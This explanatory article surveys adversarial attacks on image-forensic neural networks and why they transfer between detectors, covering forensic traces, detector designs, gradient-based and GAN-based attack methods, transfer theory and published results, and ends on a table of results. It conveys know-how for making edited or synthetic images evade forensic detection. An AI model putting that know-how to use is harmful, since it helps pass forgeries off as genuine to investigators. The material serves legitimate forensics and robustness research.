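# Why adversarial attacks trained on some image-forensic neural networks fool others they have never seen

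## What is a forensic neural network, and what does it mean for an attack to transfer?

Image forensics uses a picture's pixels to determine which device or program made it and whether anyone has edited it since. Over the past decade, convolutional neural networks (CNNs) have taken over much of this work. A CNN slides small grids of learned weights, called filters, across an image and combines their outputs, layer by layer, into a classification. A forensic CNN classifies an image by its history, such as whether it has been edited, whether it was photographed or machine-generated, or which camera model took it.

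Anyone who wants a fake image to pass as genuine has a reason to attack such a network, and an attacker with a copy of it usually succeeds. Most attackers will not have a copy, but they can attack a similar network of their own and then try the resulting image on the one they want to fool. If the image fools that network too, the attack has transferred. Attacks transfer almost every time between some pairs of forensic networks and never between others.

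### Traces in the pixels

*Forensic Similarity for Digital Images* (Mayer and Stamm, 2019) defines a forensic trace as a signal that a processing operation embeds in an image and that carries information about that operation. The camera leaves the first traces. Most digital cameras have a mosaic of colour filters over the sensor, so each sensor element records only red, green or blue light, and the camera computes the missing colours from the surrounding pixels (Verdoliva, 2020, *Media Forensics and DeepFakes*). This step, called demosaicing, follows a fixed rule that differs between camera models, and it leaves a faint periodic correlation between neighbouring pixels across the whole photograph. JPEG compression works block by block and adds a grid of slight discontinuities along the block edges. When a forger pastes in a piece of another photograph, the piece brings its own demosaicing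 pattern and JPEG grid, which typically do not match those in the rest of the image.

Resizing leaves a trace for much the same reason as demosaicing. Suppose a program stretches a row of three pixels, with brightness 100, 104 and 102, by inserting the average of each adjacent pair. The new row is 100, 102, 104, 103, 102. Every second pixel is now the exact mean of its two neighbours, a pattern created by the resizing rather than the scene. Median filtering replaces each pixel with the middle value in a small window around it. Because adjacent windows overlap, adjacent outputs are often identical. *Universal Image Manipulation Detection using Deep Siamese Convolutional Neural Network* (2018) states more generally that any edit destroys the natural statistics of neighbouring pixels and changes them in a way specific to that edit.

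Image generators leave traces in their images even though they have no lens or sensor. Many of the generators studied in this literature are generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network, the generator, learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, cannot tell from real ones. *Do GANs leave artificial fingerprints?* (2018) tested several popular GANs and found that the images from each shared a stable pattern, reliable enough to identify the source. These patterns come partly from upsampling, the repeated enlargement of small grids of numbers into a full-size picture, which leaves regularities in the frequency spectrum that natural images mostly lack. According to *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026), the traces vary with the model, the quality of its training and any later processing.

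Forensic traces don't depend on the subject of the picture. Mayer and Stamm built a network that scores whether two image patches carry the same trace. Patches from two photographs of different scenes, both taken with a Google Pixel 1, scored near one. Patches from two photographs of the same scene, one taken with a Pixel and the other with an Asus Zenfone 3, scored near zero. An object classifier should do the reverse, since it has to recognize a dog whichever phone took the picture. Forensic traces can be too weak to use. Mayer and Stamm discarded saturated patches, which look alike whatever their source, and very busy ones, where the variation in the scene may hide the trace. Closely related devices also leave nearly the same trace. The system was right about 94% of the time overall, but only 26% of the time when one patch came from an iPhone 6 and the other from an iPhone 6s.

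### The networks that recur

An ordinary CNN, given edited and unedited photographs to separate, tends to learn what is in them. To prevent this, Bayar and Stamm (2016), in *A Deep Learning Approach to Universal Image Manipulation Detection*, designed a first layer that suppresses content. Each of its filters computes a prediction error. Write $I_0$ for the brightness of the central pixel in the filter's window, $I_k$ for the others and $w_k$ for their weights; the output is

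$$r = \sum_{k \neq 0} w_k I_k - I_0, \qquad \sum_{k \neq 0} w_k = 1.$$

The central weight is thus always −1. Training can adjust the other weights, but the constraints are reapplied after every training iteration, according to *MVSS-Net* (2021). On a blank wall, the weighted sum of the neighbours equals the central pixel, so the output is zero. Elsewhere, the output is the difference between each pixel and the value predicted from its neighbours. In the stretched row above, a filter with a weight of one half on either side gives exactly zero at both inserted pixels and −1.5 at the original pixel between them, which is the kind of alternation a resizing detector needs.

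The 2016 network detected several kinds of edit with an average accuracy of 99.10%. *On the Transferability of Adversarial Examples Against CNN-Based Image Forensics* (Barni, Kallas and colleagues, 2018) calls it BSnet. It has three convolutional layers and three fully connected ones. *Constrained Convolutional Neural Networks* (Bayar and Stamm, 2018) developed the design further into the network called MISLnet. Mayer and Stamm's version of MISLnet, which has five convolutional blocks, relaxes the constraint to take in full-colour patches.

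Other forensic networks come from steganalysis, the detection of messages hidden in images, where the signal is again a tiny disturbance of the pixels. *Deep residual network for steganalysis of digital images* (2019) presents the main example, SRNet, which learns its filters freely and has no pooling in its front part, because pooling condenses neighbouring values into one and would have suppressed the hidden signal. *Deep Learning for Detecting Processing History of Images* (Boroumand and Fridrich, 2018) presents PHNet, designed to identify the processing a photograph had undergone before someone shrank and recompressed it, as happens on upload to a social network. One of its layers uses statistical moments of the feature maps (the outputs of the filters), which lets the network handle images of many sizes. TransferNet starts with a fixed high-pass filter, which passes rapid changes between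 pixels and blocks slow ones. GCnet, a deeper network with nine convolutional layers, was originally a detector of contrast adjustment.

The remaining architectures are general-purpose ones from object recognition. VGG-19 is a plain stack of layers. ResNet adds the input of each block to its output, DenseNet feeds each layer the outputs of the earlier layers in its block, and Xception splits a convolution into a spatial step for each channel and a step that mixes the channels. According to *Forensic Scanner Identification Using Machine Learning*, VGG, ResNet and Xception all gave leading results on the object-recognition benchmark ImageNet, and researchers then used such networks to identify source devices.

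Networks without a forensic front end can do forensics as well as networks that have one. Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *The Effect of Class Definitions on the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, trained six architectures with very different origins on the same photographs, and all six were about equally accurate at separating edited from unaltered patches. MISLnet, which has a forensic front end, reached 99.84%, and VGG-19, which does not, reached 99.87%. Bayar and Stamm, in *Design Principles of Convolutional Neural Networks for Multimedia Forensics*, also found that the best design depends on the task, and that manipulation detection and camera identification call for different choices. Equal accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether two networks rely on the same evidence.

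### How attackers make adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an image that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gives the wrong answer. In forensics, the wrong answer is nearly always that an edited image is unaltered. In *A Transferable Anti-Forensic Attack on Forensic CNNs Using A Generative Adversarial Network*, Zhao, Chen and Stamm (2021) write the attacker's goal as $C(A(M(I))) = \text{“unaltered”}$, where $I$ is the original photograph, $M$ is the edit, $A$ is the attack, and $C$ is the investigator's classifier. The attack must also leave the edit in place and add no visible damage.

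The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in a single step. Let $J(x, y)$ be the classifier's loss, a number that grows as its output for image $x$ moves away from label $y$. The gradient $\nabla_x J$ gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the loss changes as that pixel gets brighter. FGSM keeps only the sign:

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x, y_{\text{true}})\big).$$

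Every pixel with a nonzero gradient moves by the same small amount $\varepsilon$, up or down, in whichever direction hurts the correct answer. The iterative form (I-FGSM) takes many such steps and recomputes the gradient each time. When the attacker wants a particular answer, the sign flips and the steps go downhill towards it:

$$x^{n+1} = x^{n} - \varepsilon \, \text{sign}\big(\nabla_{x^n} J(x^{n}, y_{\text{unaltered}})\big).$$

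Projected gradient descent (PGD) follows the same procedure but, after each step, moves any pixel beyond a set limit back to that limit. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the perturbation $\delta$ that minimises $\|\delta\|^2 + c\,f(x+\delta)$, where $\|\delta\|^2$ measures the size of the change, $f$ stays positive until the classifier gives the answer the attacker wants, and $c$ sets the balance between the two terms.

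At each iteration, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA) ranks pixels by their influence on the classification and alters only the most influential. When Barni and colleagues attacked a resizing detector with the stronger I-FGSM setting, the average pixel changed by 2.53 brightness levels out of 255 and the largest change was 2.55, so practically every pixel changed by the same amount. With the stronger JSMA setting, the average change was 0.07 levels and the largest was 58.32.

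All of these methods start afresh with each image and need gradients or similar internal quantities from some network while they run. The alternative is to train a generator once and reuse it. Stamm's *Anti Forensic Attacks Using Generative Adversarial Networks* describes how the attacker trains a generator with penalties for visible distortion and for failing to fool a forensic classifier, discards everything but the generator, and then passes each new image through it. Zhao and Stamm's I-FGSM attack took a hundred gradient steps for every patch, whereas a trained generator needs one forward pass. The generator of Zhao and colleagues accepts colour images of any size. A trained generator must also have learned something that holds across images in general, because it is not optimised again for each new image.

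### What the attacker knows, and what differs

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the target detector's weights and can train directly against it. With query access, the attacker sees only the detector's outputs, but can submit images, record the decisions, train a substitute network to reproduce them and attack the substitute. An attacker with partial knowledge might know the architecture but not the training images, and would build an approximate copy from other data. In the zero-knowledge setting, the attacker knows only that a detector exists and relies on transfer alone. Stamm considers this the most realistic setting, the hardest for the attacker and the least studied. He also notes that an attacker's access can change over a detector's life, since attackers can query the detector if its outputs become public and gain white-box access if it leaks.

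Stamm uses "black box" only for query access, while Zhao and colleagues use it for limited knowledge in general. Even in their hardest scenario, where the attacker doesn't know the target's architecture or training images, the attacker still knows which edits the investigator trained on, and at what strengths.

Researchers have known about transfer since they began studying adversarial examples in deep networks. Szegedy and colleagues reported in 2014 that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, including networks with a different architecture and networks trained on a different portion of the data. Papernot and colleagues studied transfer systematically in 2016. Barni and colleagues took from this earlier literature the terms that classify forensic experiments by what differs between source and target, and their own experiments include an example of each type. They used two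 photograph collections, RAISE (uncompressed images from three cameras) and VISION (smartphone and tablet images).

| Mismatch | Source detector | Target detector |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-training (training data differ) | BSnet trained on RAISE | BSnet trained on VISION |
| Cross-model (architectures differ) | BSnet trained on RAISE | GCnet trained on RAISE |
| Cross-model-and-training (both differ) | BSnet trained on VISION | GCnet trained on RAISE |

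Forensic networks can also differ in the classes they sort images into, a difference Zhao and Stamm later isolated. One network may separate only "unaltered" from "manipulated", while another with the same architecture and training images has a class for each kind of edit, or for each edit at each strength.

### Measuring distortion and success

The perturbation budget is the largest change an attack may make to any one pixel. A budget of 8/255 allows eight brightness levels either way. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the overall change instead. With MSE as the mean of the squared pixel differences,

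$$\text{PSNR} = 10 \log_{10} \frac{255^2}{\text{MSE}} \ \text{dB},$$

and a higher figure means a closer match. The budget sets a floor under the PSNR. If every pixel moves by one hundredth of the range, the formula gives 40 dB, and Barni and colleagues duly measured 40.02 dB for the I-FGSM attack above. If every pixel moves by 8/255, it gives about 30 dB.

A high PSNR does not guarantee that a change is invisible. The JSMA attack with isolated jumps of about 58 levels scored 46.04 dB, better than the uniform shift. Many papers therefore also report SSIM, a structural similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. Zhao and colleagues compare the attacked image with the edited one rather than the original photograph, so their figures measure only the damage from the attack.

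Saving an attacked image can also erase small changes, because gradient attacks produce fractional brightness values and ordinary image files store whole numbers. A shift of a quarter of a level, for example, is lost in rounding. Barni and colleagues ran their attacks both with and without rounding, while Zhao and colleagues saved every attacked patch to disk and read it back before testing it.

Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked images that a detector classifies as authentic. Zhao and Stamm calculate a transferability score by dividing the ASR on the target, the unseen network, by the ASR on the source, the network the attack was built against. A score of 1 means the attack fools both networks equally often, and a score above 1 means it fools the target more often. The score needs to be read alongside the ASRs, because an attack that fools both networks 5% of the time also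 scores 1. Stamm's slides use another measure, the probability that a detector catches an attacked fake when its threshold allows 10% false alarms, so a lower number means a more successful attack.

Papers also differ on which images they count towards the ASR, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose a target detector passes 100 of 1,000 edited images as authentic before any attack, and 370 after it, including the original 100. The ASR is 37% over all the images, but 30% (270 of 900) over those the detector had caught. If a weaker detector misses 400 images at the start and the attack again succeeds on 30% of the rest, the ASR over all images rises to 58% (580 of 1,000), though the attack is no more effective. In general, if $m$ is the share missed beforehand, $a$ is the success rate on the remainder, and no missed image becomes detectable again, the ASR over all images is $m +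 (1-m)a$, so an attack that does nothing still scores $m$.

The definition in Zhao and colleagues does not exclude images the target already misclassified. Their editing detectors averaged over 99% accuracy, so the omission hardly matters there. It would matter a great deal for a detector that already missed many images from a generator absent from its training data.

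## Why would an attack on one network fool another at all?

Whether an attack transfers depends on how the target network's output responds to pixel changes chosen for the source network. For small changes, a short calculation gives this response from the two networks' gradients. It is harder to explain why separately trained networks have similar gradients. Researchers have proposed several explanations, nearly all based on experiments with handwritten digits, everyday objects or malware.

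### The gradient calculation

Give each detector a score that rises as its decision moves from "edited" towards "unaltered", and call the rise that flips the decision the margin. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the source detector's score with respect to the pixels, and $g_t$ the gradient of the target's. A small change $\delta$ to the image alters the target's score by approximately $\delta \cdot g_t$, which is each pixel's change times its gradient, added up over the image. An attacker who holds only the source, and allows a total change of length $e$, gains most on the source by moving straight along its gradient, so $\delta = e\,g_s/\|g_s\|$. The target's score then rises by

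$$\Delta_t \approx e\,\frac{g_s \cdot g_t}{\|g_s\|} = e\,\|g_t\|\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two gradients. The length of the source's gradient cancels out.

Suppose an image has two pixels, the source's gradient is $g_s = (3, 4)$, and the attack takes a step of length 0.5. The gradient has length 5, so the attack changes the pixels by (0.3, 0.4) and raises the source's score by 2.5. Suppose also that the target has a margin of 2. If the target's gradient is (4, 3), its score rises by 0.3 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.4 and the attack succeeds. If its gradient is (4, −3), its score changes by 0.3 × 4 − 0.4 × 3 = 0 and the attack fails. Although the attack transfers to only one of these targets, both are equally easy to attack directly, because both gradients have length 5 and an attacker with access to either target could raise its score by 2.5 with a step of the same length.

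The same reasoning applies to attacks that limit the change to each pixel, though they measure length differently. A sign attack that changes each pixel by 0.5 raises the (4, 3) target's score by 3.5 and the (4, −3) target's score by 0.5.

The formula also implies that the target errs when $\cos\theta$ exceeds its margin divided by $e\|g_t\|$, which is 2/2.5 = 0.8 in the example. A steeper target has a lower threshold, so a less closely aligned attack can fool it. If the target's gradient were ten times as long, a cosine just above 0.08 would be enough, and the two gradients could be almost at right angles.

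Nothing in the formula refers to architecture. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) illustrates this with two networks that compute the same function through different internal representations. Suppose one network turns an image into the pair $(a, b)$ and outputs the first number, while the other turns it into $(b, a)$ and outputs the second. Any change to the pixels affects both outputs identically, so a pixel attack transfers perfectly. But an attack that adds 1 to the first internal number raises only the first network's output. Forensic attackers alter pixels, so a different architecture does not protect a detector that responds to pixels in the same way as the network the attack was trained on.

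The calculation assumes that the gradient stays roughly constant over the step, which holds for small steps and for nearly linear networks. A network is called $\beta$-smooth if its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ per unit of distance, so a smaller $\beta$ means a smoother network. For a step of length $e$, the error in the linear estimate is at most $\beta e^2/2$. With $\beta = 4$ in the example, the error could reach 0.5, so the actual rise could be 1.9 instead of the predicted 2.4, which is short of the margin. Doubling the step doubles the predicted rise but quadruples the possible error. Iterative attacks also recompute the source's gradient as they go, and two networks that agree at the original image may disagree further along the path.

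### Three measurable factors

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) derived the same relation for a classifier's loss in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* and identified two factors in it. The first is the size of the target's input gradient, which limits how much any small change can increase the loss. The second is gradient alignment, the cosine above, which equals the loss increase from the transferred attack divided by the increase from a direct attack of the same length.

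A third factor is how much the source network's loss surface varies with its training sample. To measure this, researchers train the source repeatedly on fresh samples from the same population and compute the variance of its loss at a given image. If the variance is high, the peaks the attack climbs depend partly on the particular sample the source was trained on, so an attack that ends on such a peak may fail even against the same kind of network trained on other images.

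The main experiment used handwritten 8s and 9s and was repeated ten times. The source and target models each trained on 5,900 digits, with no overlap. Each learning method, including linear and nonlinear support vector machines, logistic regression and small neural networks, had a complex version and a simple, strongly regularised one (regularisation penalises complicated solutions during training). Within each method, the simple version had smaller input gradients and resisted direct attacks better. Simple versions were also better sources on average, even with only a fifth of the source training data, and they had less variable loss surfaces. Alignment had a statistically significant correlation with the ratio of transferred to direct attack success. A second experiment, on Android malware, confirmed the main findings.

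Simpler classifiers are therefore harder to fool and produce attacks that transfer better. *Improving Adversarial Transferability via Model Alignment* (2023) reports a similar pattern in image networks. After a source network was trained to agree more closely with other networks, its gradients shrank, its loss surface flattened, and its attacks transferred better. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Controllable Non-transferability* (2020) cites earlier work by Wu and colleagues that also associated transfer with lower capacity, similar architecture, and high accuracy.

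Gradient sizes can only be compared between classifiers that use the same learning method. The complex logistic classifier had the largest gradients in the digit experiment but was not the most vulnerable. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, have no gradients, yet attacks built on other classifiers fooled them with small changes to the digits. In one tree, the decision depended on whether a pixel exceeded 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the attack had raised that pixel from 0 to 0.028. On the malware data, where an attack changes only a few features, the forests resisted attacks much better. A complete explanation of transfer must therefore also include the position of the decision boundary, the surface in the space of images where a classifier's answer changes.

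### Mathematical bounds on transfer

*TRS* (2021) turned alignment and smoothness into limits on the probability of transfer. Its lower bound for a targeted attack, one aimed at a chosen class, has the form

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \geq C - k\sqrt{1 - S_{\min}},$$

where $S_{\min}$ is the smallest cosine between the two networks' loss gradients over all inputs and labels. $C$ is larger when the attack usually works on the source and both networks are accurate on clean images. Rougher networks have a smaller $C$ and a larger $k$, so the guarantee weakens. Because $S_{\min}$ is a worst case, one input on which the gradients point in opposite directions can empty the bound of content, even if they agree almost everywhere else. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) makes the theory easier to test by defining smoothness over a given data distribution, where researchers can measure it.

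*Tuning for Two Adversaries* (2025) states the matching upper bound for untargeted attacks, in which any wrong answer counts:

$$\Pr(\text{transfer}) \leq \frac{\xi_s + \xi_t}{\ell_{\min} - eB\left(1 + \sqrt{(1 + S_{\max})/2}\right) - \beta e^2}.$$

Here $\xi_s$ and $\xi_t$ are the networks' average losses on clean images, $\ell_{\min}$ is a minimum loss, $B$ is the largest gradient length, and $S_{\max}$ is the largest cosine. The bound applies only while the denominator is positive. If, for illustration, the clean losses are 0.01 each, $\ell_{\min} = 1$, $eB = 0.3$ and $\beta e^2 = 0.1$, attacks transfer at most 6.7% of the time when the gradients are perfectly aligned and at most 5.2% when they are orthogonal. Doubling the step makes the denominator zero or negative at every value of $S_{\max}$, so the bound no longer applies. With these numbers, the bound depends more on the step being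 small than on the angle between the gradients.

Both bounds include smoothness because two jagged decision boundaries can run side by side even when their local gradients are orthogonal, just as two jagged lines can run side by side across a page while their individual segments meet at right angles. An attack that crosses one boundary will then probably cross the other. *TRS* therefore concludes that only orthogonal gradients combined with smooth networks guarantee low transfer. *DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence based on making gradients disagree, gives a simpler bound proportional to the step size, the gradient size and a measure of gradient agreement. Taken literally, that bound falls to zero for orthogonal gradients, which can hold only where curvature is negligible, since the leftover term $\beta e^2/2$ does not depend on the angle.

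Other recent theory measures the disagreement between networks directly instead of using the angle. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) bounds the attacker's loss on the target by the sum of the loss on the source, a term for how sharply the source's loss varies near the attacked image, and the greatest discrepancy between the two networks in that neighbourhood. The attacker can reduce only the first two. *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) derives a lower bound on the success of targeted attacks of the form $1 - 2\kappa/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the margin by which an idealised attack reaches the chosen class and $\kappa$ limits the average disagreement between networks. The guarantee improves as the margin grows relative to the disagreement. If $\kappa$ is 0.5, a margin of 1 guarantees nothing and a margin of 2 guarantees 75% success.

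These results support the idea that alignment and smoothness matter, but they do not predict a success rate for any real pair of detectors. They also assume the similarity between networks without explaining it.

### Shared fragile features

One explanation for the similarity is that the networks learn the same patterns from the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled $y = +1$ and $y = -1$, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

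$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] \geq \rho > 0.$$

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change the attacker may make:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x + \delta)\Big] \geq \gamma > 0.$$

A feature that meets the first condition but fails the second for every $\gamma$ is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only usefulness, so networks learn non-robust features along with robust ones. Two networks trained on similar data are likely to learn similar non-robust features, and a change that reverses one of these will mislead both networks.

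The paper tested this with deliberately mislabelled data. It assigned each class in CIFAR-10, a standard set of photographs in ten classes, a different class as its new label, then used a trained network to make a small adversarial change that pushed each image towards its new label. To a person, every label in the resulting set looks wrong. A new network trained on this set nevertheless classified 43.7% of untouched test images correctly by their true labels, where guessing would give about 10%. On a restricted version of ImageNet, the figure was 64.4%. Learning from the visible content would have led the new network to the wrong classes, so it must have learned from the adversarial changes, and what it learned also worked on ordinary photographs.

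In a variant with randomly chosen labels, accuracy rose to 63.3% on CIFAR-10 and 87.9% on restricted ImageNet. This variant is a slightly less clean test because the attack can also strengthen robust features a little. Goh later showed that this effect alone yields a small amount of accuracy.

To connect the features with transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on a mislabelled set built with a ResNet-50. Attacks on the ResNet-50 most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from this set. Five architectures make a small sample, and general similarity to ResNet-50 might produce both results. In support of the connection, Nakkiran constructed adversarial changes that do not transfer and found that a network cannot learn a good classifier from them. The fragile-features account thus covers adversarial examples that exploit real patterns in the data, but not those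 that exploit peculiarities of one network. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) also found that fragile features are entangled with robust ones, and used the relationship to build targeted attacks that transfer well.

### Shared directions and nearby boundaries

According to *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), Goodfellow and colleagues attributed adversarial examples to the nearly linear behaviour of networks. In their view, adversarial examples fill broad, continuous regions, the direction of a change matters more than its exact end point, and networks that learn similar functions can be fooled by changes in the same directions.

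In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted the perpendicular directions in which an attack can succeed. They proved that at most $1/\alpha^2$ mutually perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with a given gradient. If the largest allowed change could raise the loss by five times the amount needed for an error, $\alpha$ can be as low as 0.2, which allows up to 25 directions. For two fully connected networks trained on handwritten digits, they found an average of 44.28 perpendicular attack directions on the source, of which 24.87 also fooled the target. For two CNNs, the averages were 15.18 and 2.24. Even so, random changes from the space spanned by these few directions fooled the source CNN 80% of the time and the target 63%.

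They also measured the distance between the networks' decision boundaries. Starting from a digit and moving in a straight line, they recorded where each classifier changed its answer. For most pairs, the gap between the two boundaries was smaller than the distance from the digit to either one, in both random and adversarial directions. In one comparison, an attack had to change the image by 1.64 units to fool the source network, and the target's boundary lay another 0.32 away on average. After adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, the gap grew to 0.63. The experiments allowed changes of length 5, so attacks could easily cross both boundaries.

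*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) studied larger networks and found that untargeted examples transfer easily. Slides by Gao (2017) list two of its observations that seem to conflict: different networks' gradients are almost orthogonal, yet their decision boundaries align well. Both can be true because the required cosine is small when the budget is several times what a direct attack needs, so weak alignment is enough. In the jagged-line picture, attacks can transfer even without local alignment. Many forensic detectors have only two classes, so an edited image can be misclassified in only one way, and targeted and untargeted attacks are the same.

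*Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) reports an objection to the boundary account, which is that similarity is symmetric but transfer often succeeds in only one direction. A difference in gradient size can cause this. Suppose detector A has gradient (3, 4), detector B has gradient (0.8, 0.6), and both have a margin of 2. The cosine between the gradients is 0.96. With a step of 0.5, an attack built on B raises A's score by 2.4 and succeeds, while an attack built on A raises B's score by only 0.48 and fails.

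Tramèr and colleagues also found a case in which attacks did not transfer. They trained a linear and a quadratic classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and attacks transferred between them more than 60% of the time. They then altered two central pixels in every image, giving them opposite signs in 3s and the same sign in 7s. A linear classifier cannot use this pattern, because neither pixel alone distinguishes the digits, but a quadratic classifier can multiply the two and check the sign. The usual changes still easily fooled the linear classifier, and flipping the sign of a central pixel easily fooled the quadratic one, but neither attack worked on the other classifier. Fooling both required combining the two changes, which is also the idea behind attacking several detectors together.

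### Fragility inherited from pretraining

Networks can also share features because they start from the same weights. Designers often take a network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tune it, which means they continue training it on the new task. Zhang, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *ImageNet Pre-training also Transfers Non-Robustness*, compared fine-tuned networks with identical ones trained from scratch, on seven datasets. The table gives the percentage of images classified correctly on four of the datasets, before and after a small PGD attack. Alphabet is a set of noisy letter images made for the study.

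| Dataset | From scratch, clean | From scratch, attacked | Fine-tuned, clean | Fine-tuned, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pets | 60.62 | 40.23 | 89.78 | 15.70 |
| Cars | 74.54 | 53.61 | 81.25 | 18.57 |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.44 | 57.33 | 95.54 | 1.34 |
| Alphabet | 100.00 | 99.92 | 99.94 | 2.90 |

Pretraining improved accuracy on clean images where data were scarce, but it made the networks much more vulnerable to attack on every dataset. On Alphabet, it brought no benefit. The paper states that the fine-tuned networks did worse under every other attack tested, but its results include two exceptions, one on Flowers and one on Food.

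A further experiment used universal perturbations, single patterns that mislead a network on most images, computed from only the original pretrained network. These patterns sharply reduced the accuracy of the fine-tuned networks but had little effect on networks trained from scratch for the same tasks. The fine-tuned networks had evidently kept specific fragile features from ImageNet. Fragility also tended to increase with the distance between the new dataset and ImageNet, and it decreased in larger networks. The experiment did not test attacks between two fine-tuned networks, but if both keep the same inherited features, an attack on either should affect the other.

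### Predictions for forensic networks

A forensic detector must separate images that differ very little. Suppose a resized patch and an unaltered one are a distance $d$ apart, and the detector scores them −2 and +2. Somewhere on the line between them, its gradient must have a length of at least $4/d$, so detecting fainter traces requires a steeper function. The gradient account therefore predicts that direct attacks on accurate forensic CNNs will almost always succeed, and that the alignment between two networks' gradients will explain most of the differences in transfer. Steep functions that quickly level off are also strongly curved, so the linear estimate should fail at smaller steps than it does for object classifiers. Anyone with two detectors can check these predictions by computing their gradients on clean images and comparing the predicted and actual changes in score as the step grows.

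Forensic traces closely fit the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. In the stretched row of five pixels from the previous section, raising the second pixel by one brightness level changes the prediction-error filter's outputs from 0, −1.5 and 0 to −1, −1 and 0, which removes the alternation that reveals resizing. An attack on such a trace should transfer to any network that depends on the same trace, but not to others. Since traces vary with the camera and the compression, a change of training data could prevent transfer even between identical architectures. For the same reason, the loss surface should vary between training sets, which would make forensic CNNs poor sources of transferable attacks. Retraining one detector on several photograph collections would measure that variance.

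The mislabelling experiment would work here too. An experimenter would push edited patches towards "unaltered" and unaltered patches towards "edited", label each patch with the class it was pushed towards, train a second architecture on these patches and test it on clean ones. Accuracy above 50% would mean that the attack had added a real trace of the other class. Accuracy below 50% would mean that the second network had learned the surviving original trace with the labels reversed, and that the attack had exploited something peculiar to the source network.

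The example of the two altered pixels may be the closest analogue to forensics. Resizing a JPEG photograph creates new correlations between neighbouring pixels and disturbs the camera's demosaicing pattern and the compression grid. Any of these traces could support an accurate detector, and two detectors that rely on different ones could both score above 99% without sharing a weakness. An attack on one would then fail to transfer to the other, however large the perturbation. If the detectors' decision boundaries are only some distance apart, the attack should transfer once the perturbation is large enough. One could distinguish the two cases by extending a failed attack along its own direction and checking whether the target's output ever changes, provided the perturbation stays small enough to leave the forensic traces readable.

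Tramèr and colleagues shifted images of digits along the difference between the average 3 and the average 7, without using any network, and a CNN's accuracy fell from 99.9% to 76%. The same kind of shift could be tested on forensic networks. It should have almost no effect on networks that detect resizing, because the trace of resizing lies in the relations between pixels and barely alters the average image. It could work better against networks that detect generated images, since several GANs leave a stable pattern that survives averaging.

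If the inheritance account is right, detectors fine-tuned from the same ImageNet weights should be vulnerable to one another's attacks, and detectors trained from scratch should be less so. The inherited fragility should also be severe, because forensic tasks are far from object recognition. Comparing off-the-shelf detectors cannot test this properly, because those with different pretraining usually also differ in architecture and training data. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) separates these factors by using 60 detectors, one for each combination of six backbones, two pretraining strategies and five training sets. This gives 3,540 ordered pairs in which the source and target detectors differ.

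## Why did early tests find that attacks on forensic networks rarely transfer?

Earlier studies had found that attacks on object classifiers often transfer, but the first tests on forensic networks, in 2018, found that attacks mostly failed on any network except the one used to build them. One reason is that forensic networks can rely on different traces. Another is that most of the attacks stopped as soon as the source network gave the wrong answer. Later versions that continued past that point transferred much better.

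The first tests attacked camera identification. In *On the vulnerability of deep learning to adversarial attacks*, Marra, Gragnaniello and Verdoliva (2018) attacked networks that decide which of 29 camera models took a photograph. The attacker had the whole network in some tests and only its training images in others. According to Barni and colleagues, the attacks that had to transfer, which added adversarial noise, succeeded in at most 40% of cases, and often in far fewer. *SpoC Spoofing Camera Fingerprints* (Cozzolino, 2021) instead used a generator that inserts the traces of a real camera into synthetic images. The generator needs only images from the camera it imitates, and it easily fooled camera-model detectors.

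### Two edits, two architectures, two photograph collections

Barni and colleagues wanted to test simpler decisions than a choice among 29 cameras and to separate the effect of training data from the effect of architecture. Each of their networks distinguished unaltered patches from patches with one kind of edit, either shrinking the image to 80% of its original size or median filtering with a 5×5 window. The networks were between 96.6% and 99.5% accurate. The researchers tested 500 attacked images for each combination of networks and attack, so a rate of 0.2% means about one image.

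The table gives the percentage of attacked images that fooled the target. On the source network, every attack succeeded at least 98% of the time.

| Edit | Source → target | I-FGSM, stronger | I-FGSM, weaker | JSMA, stronger | JSMA, weaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resizing | BSnet (RAISE) → BSnet (VISION) | 69.2 | 4.9 | 78.2 | 11 |
| Resizing | BSnet (VISION) → BSnet (RAISE) | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
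| Resizing | BSnet (RAISE) → GCnet (RAISE) | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 |
| Resizing | BSnet (VISION) → GCnet (RAISE) | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Median | BSnet (RAISE) → BSnet (VISION) | 84.5 | 4 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| Median | BSnet (VISION) → BSnet (RAISE) | 94.2 | 7 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Median | BSnet (RAISE) → GCnet (RAISE) | 82.5 | 18.1 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Median | BSnet (VISION) → GCnet (RAISE) | 79.6 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

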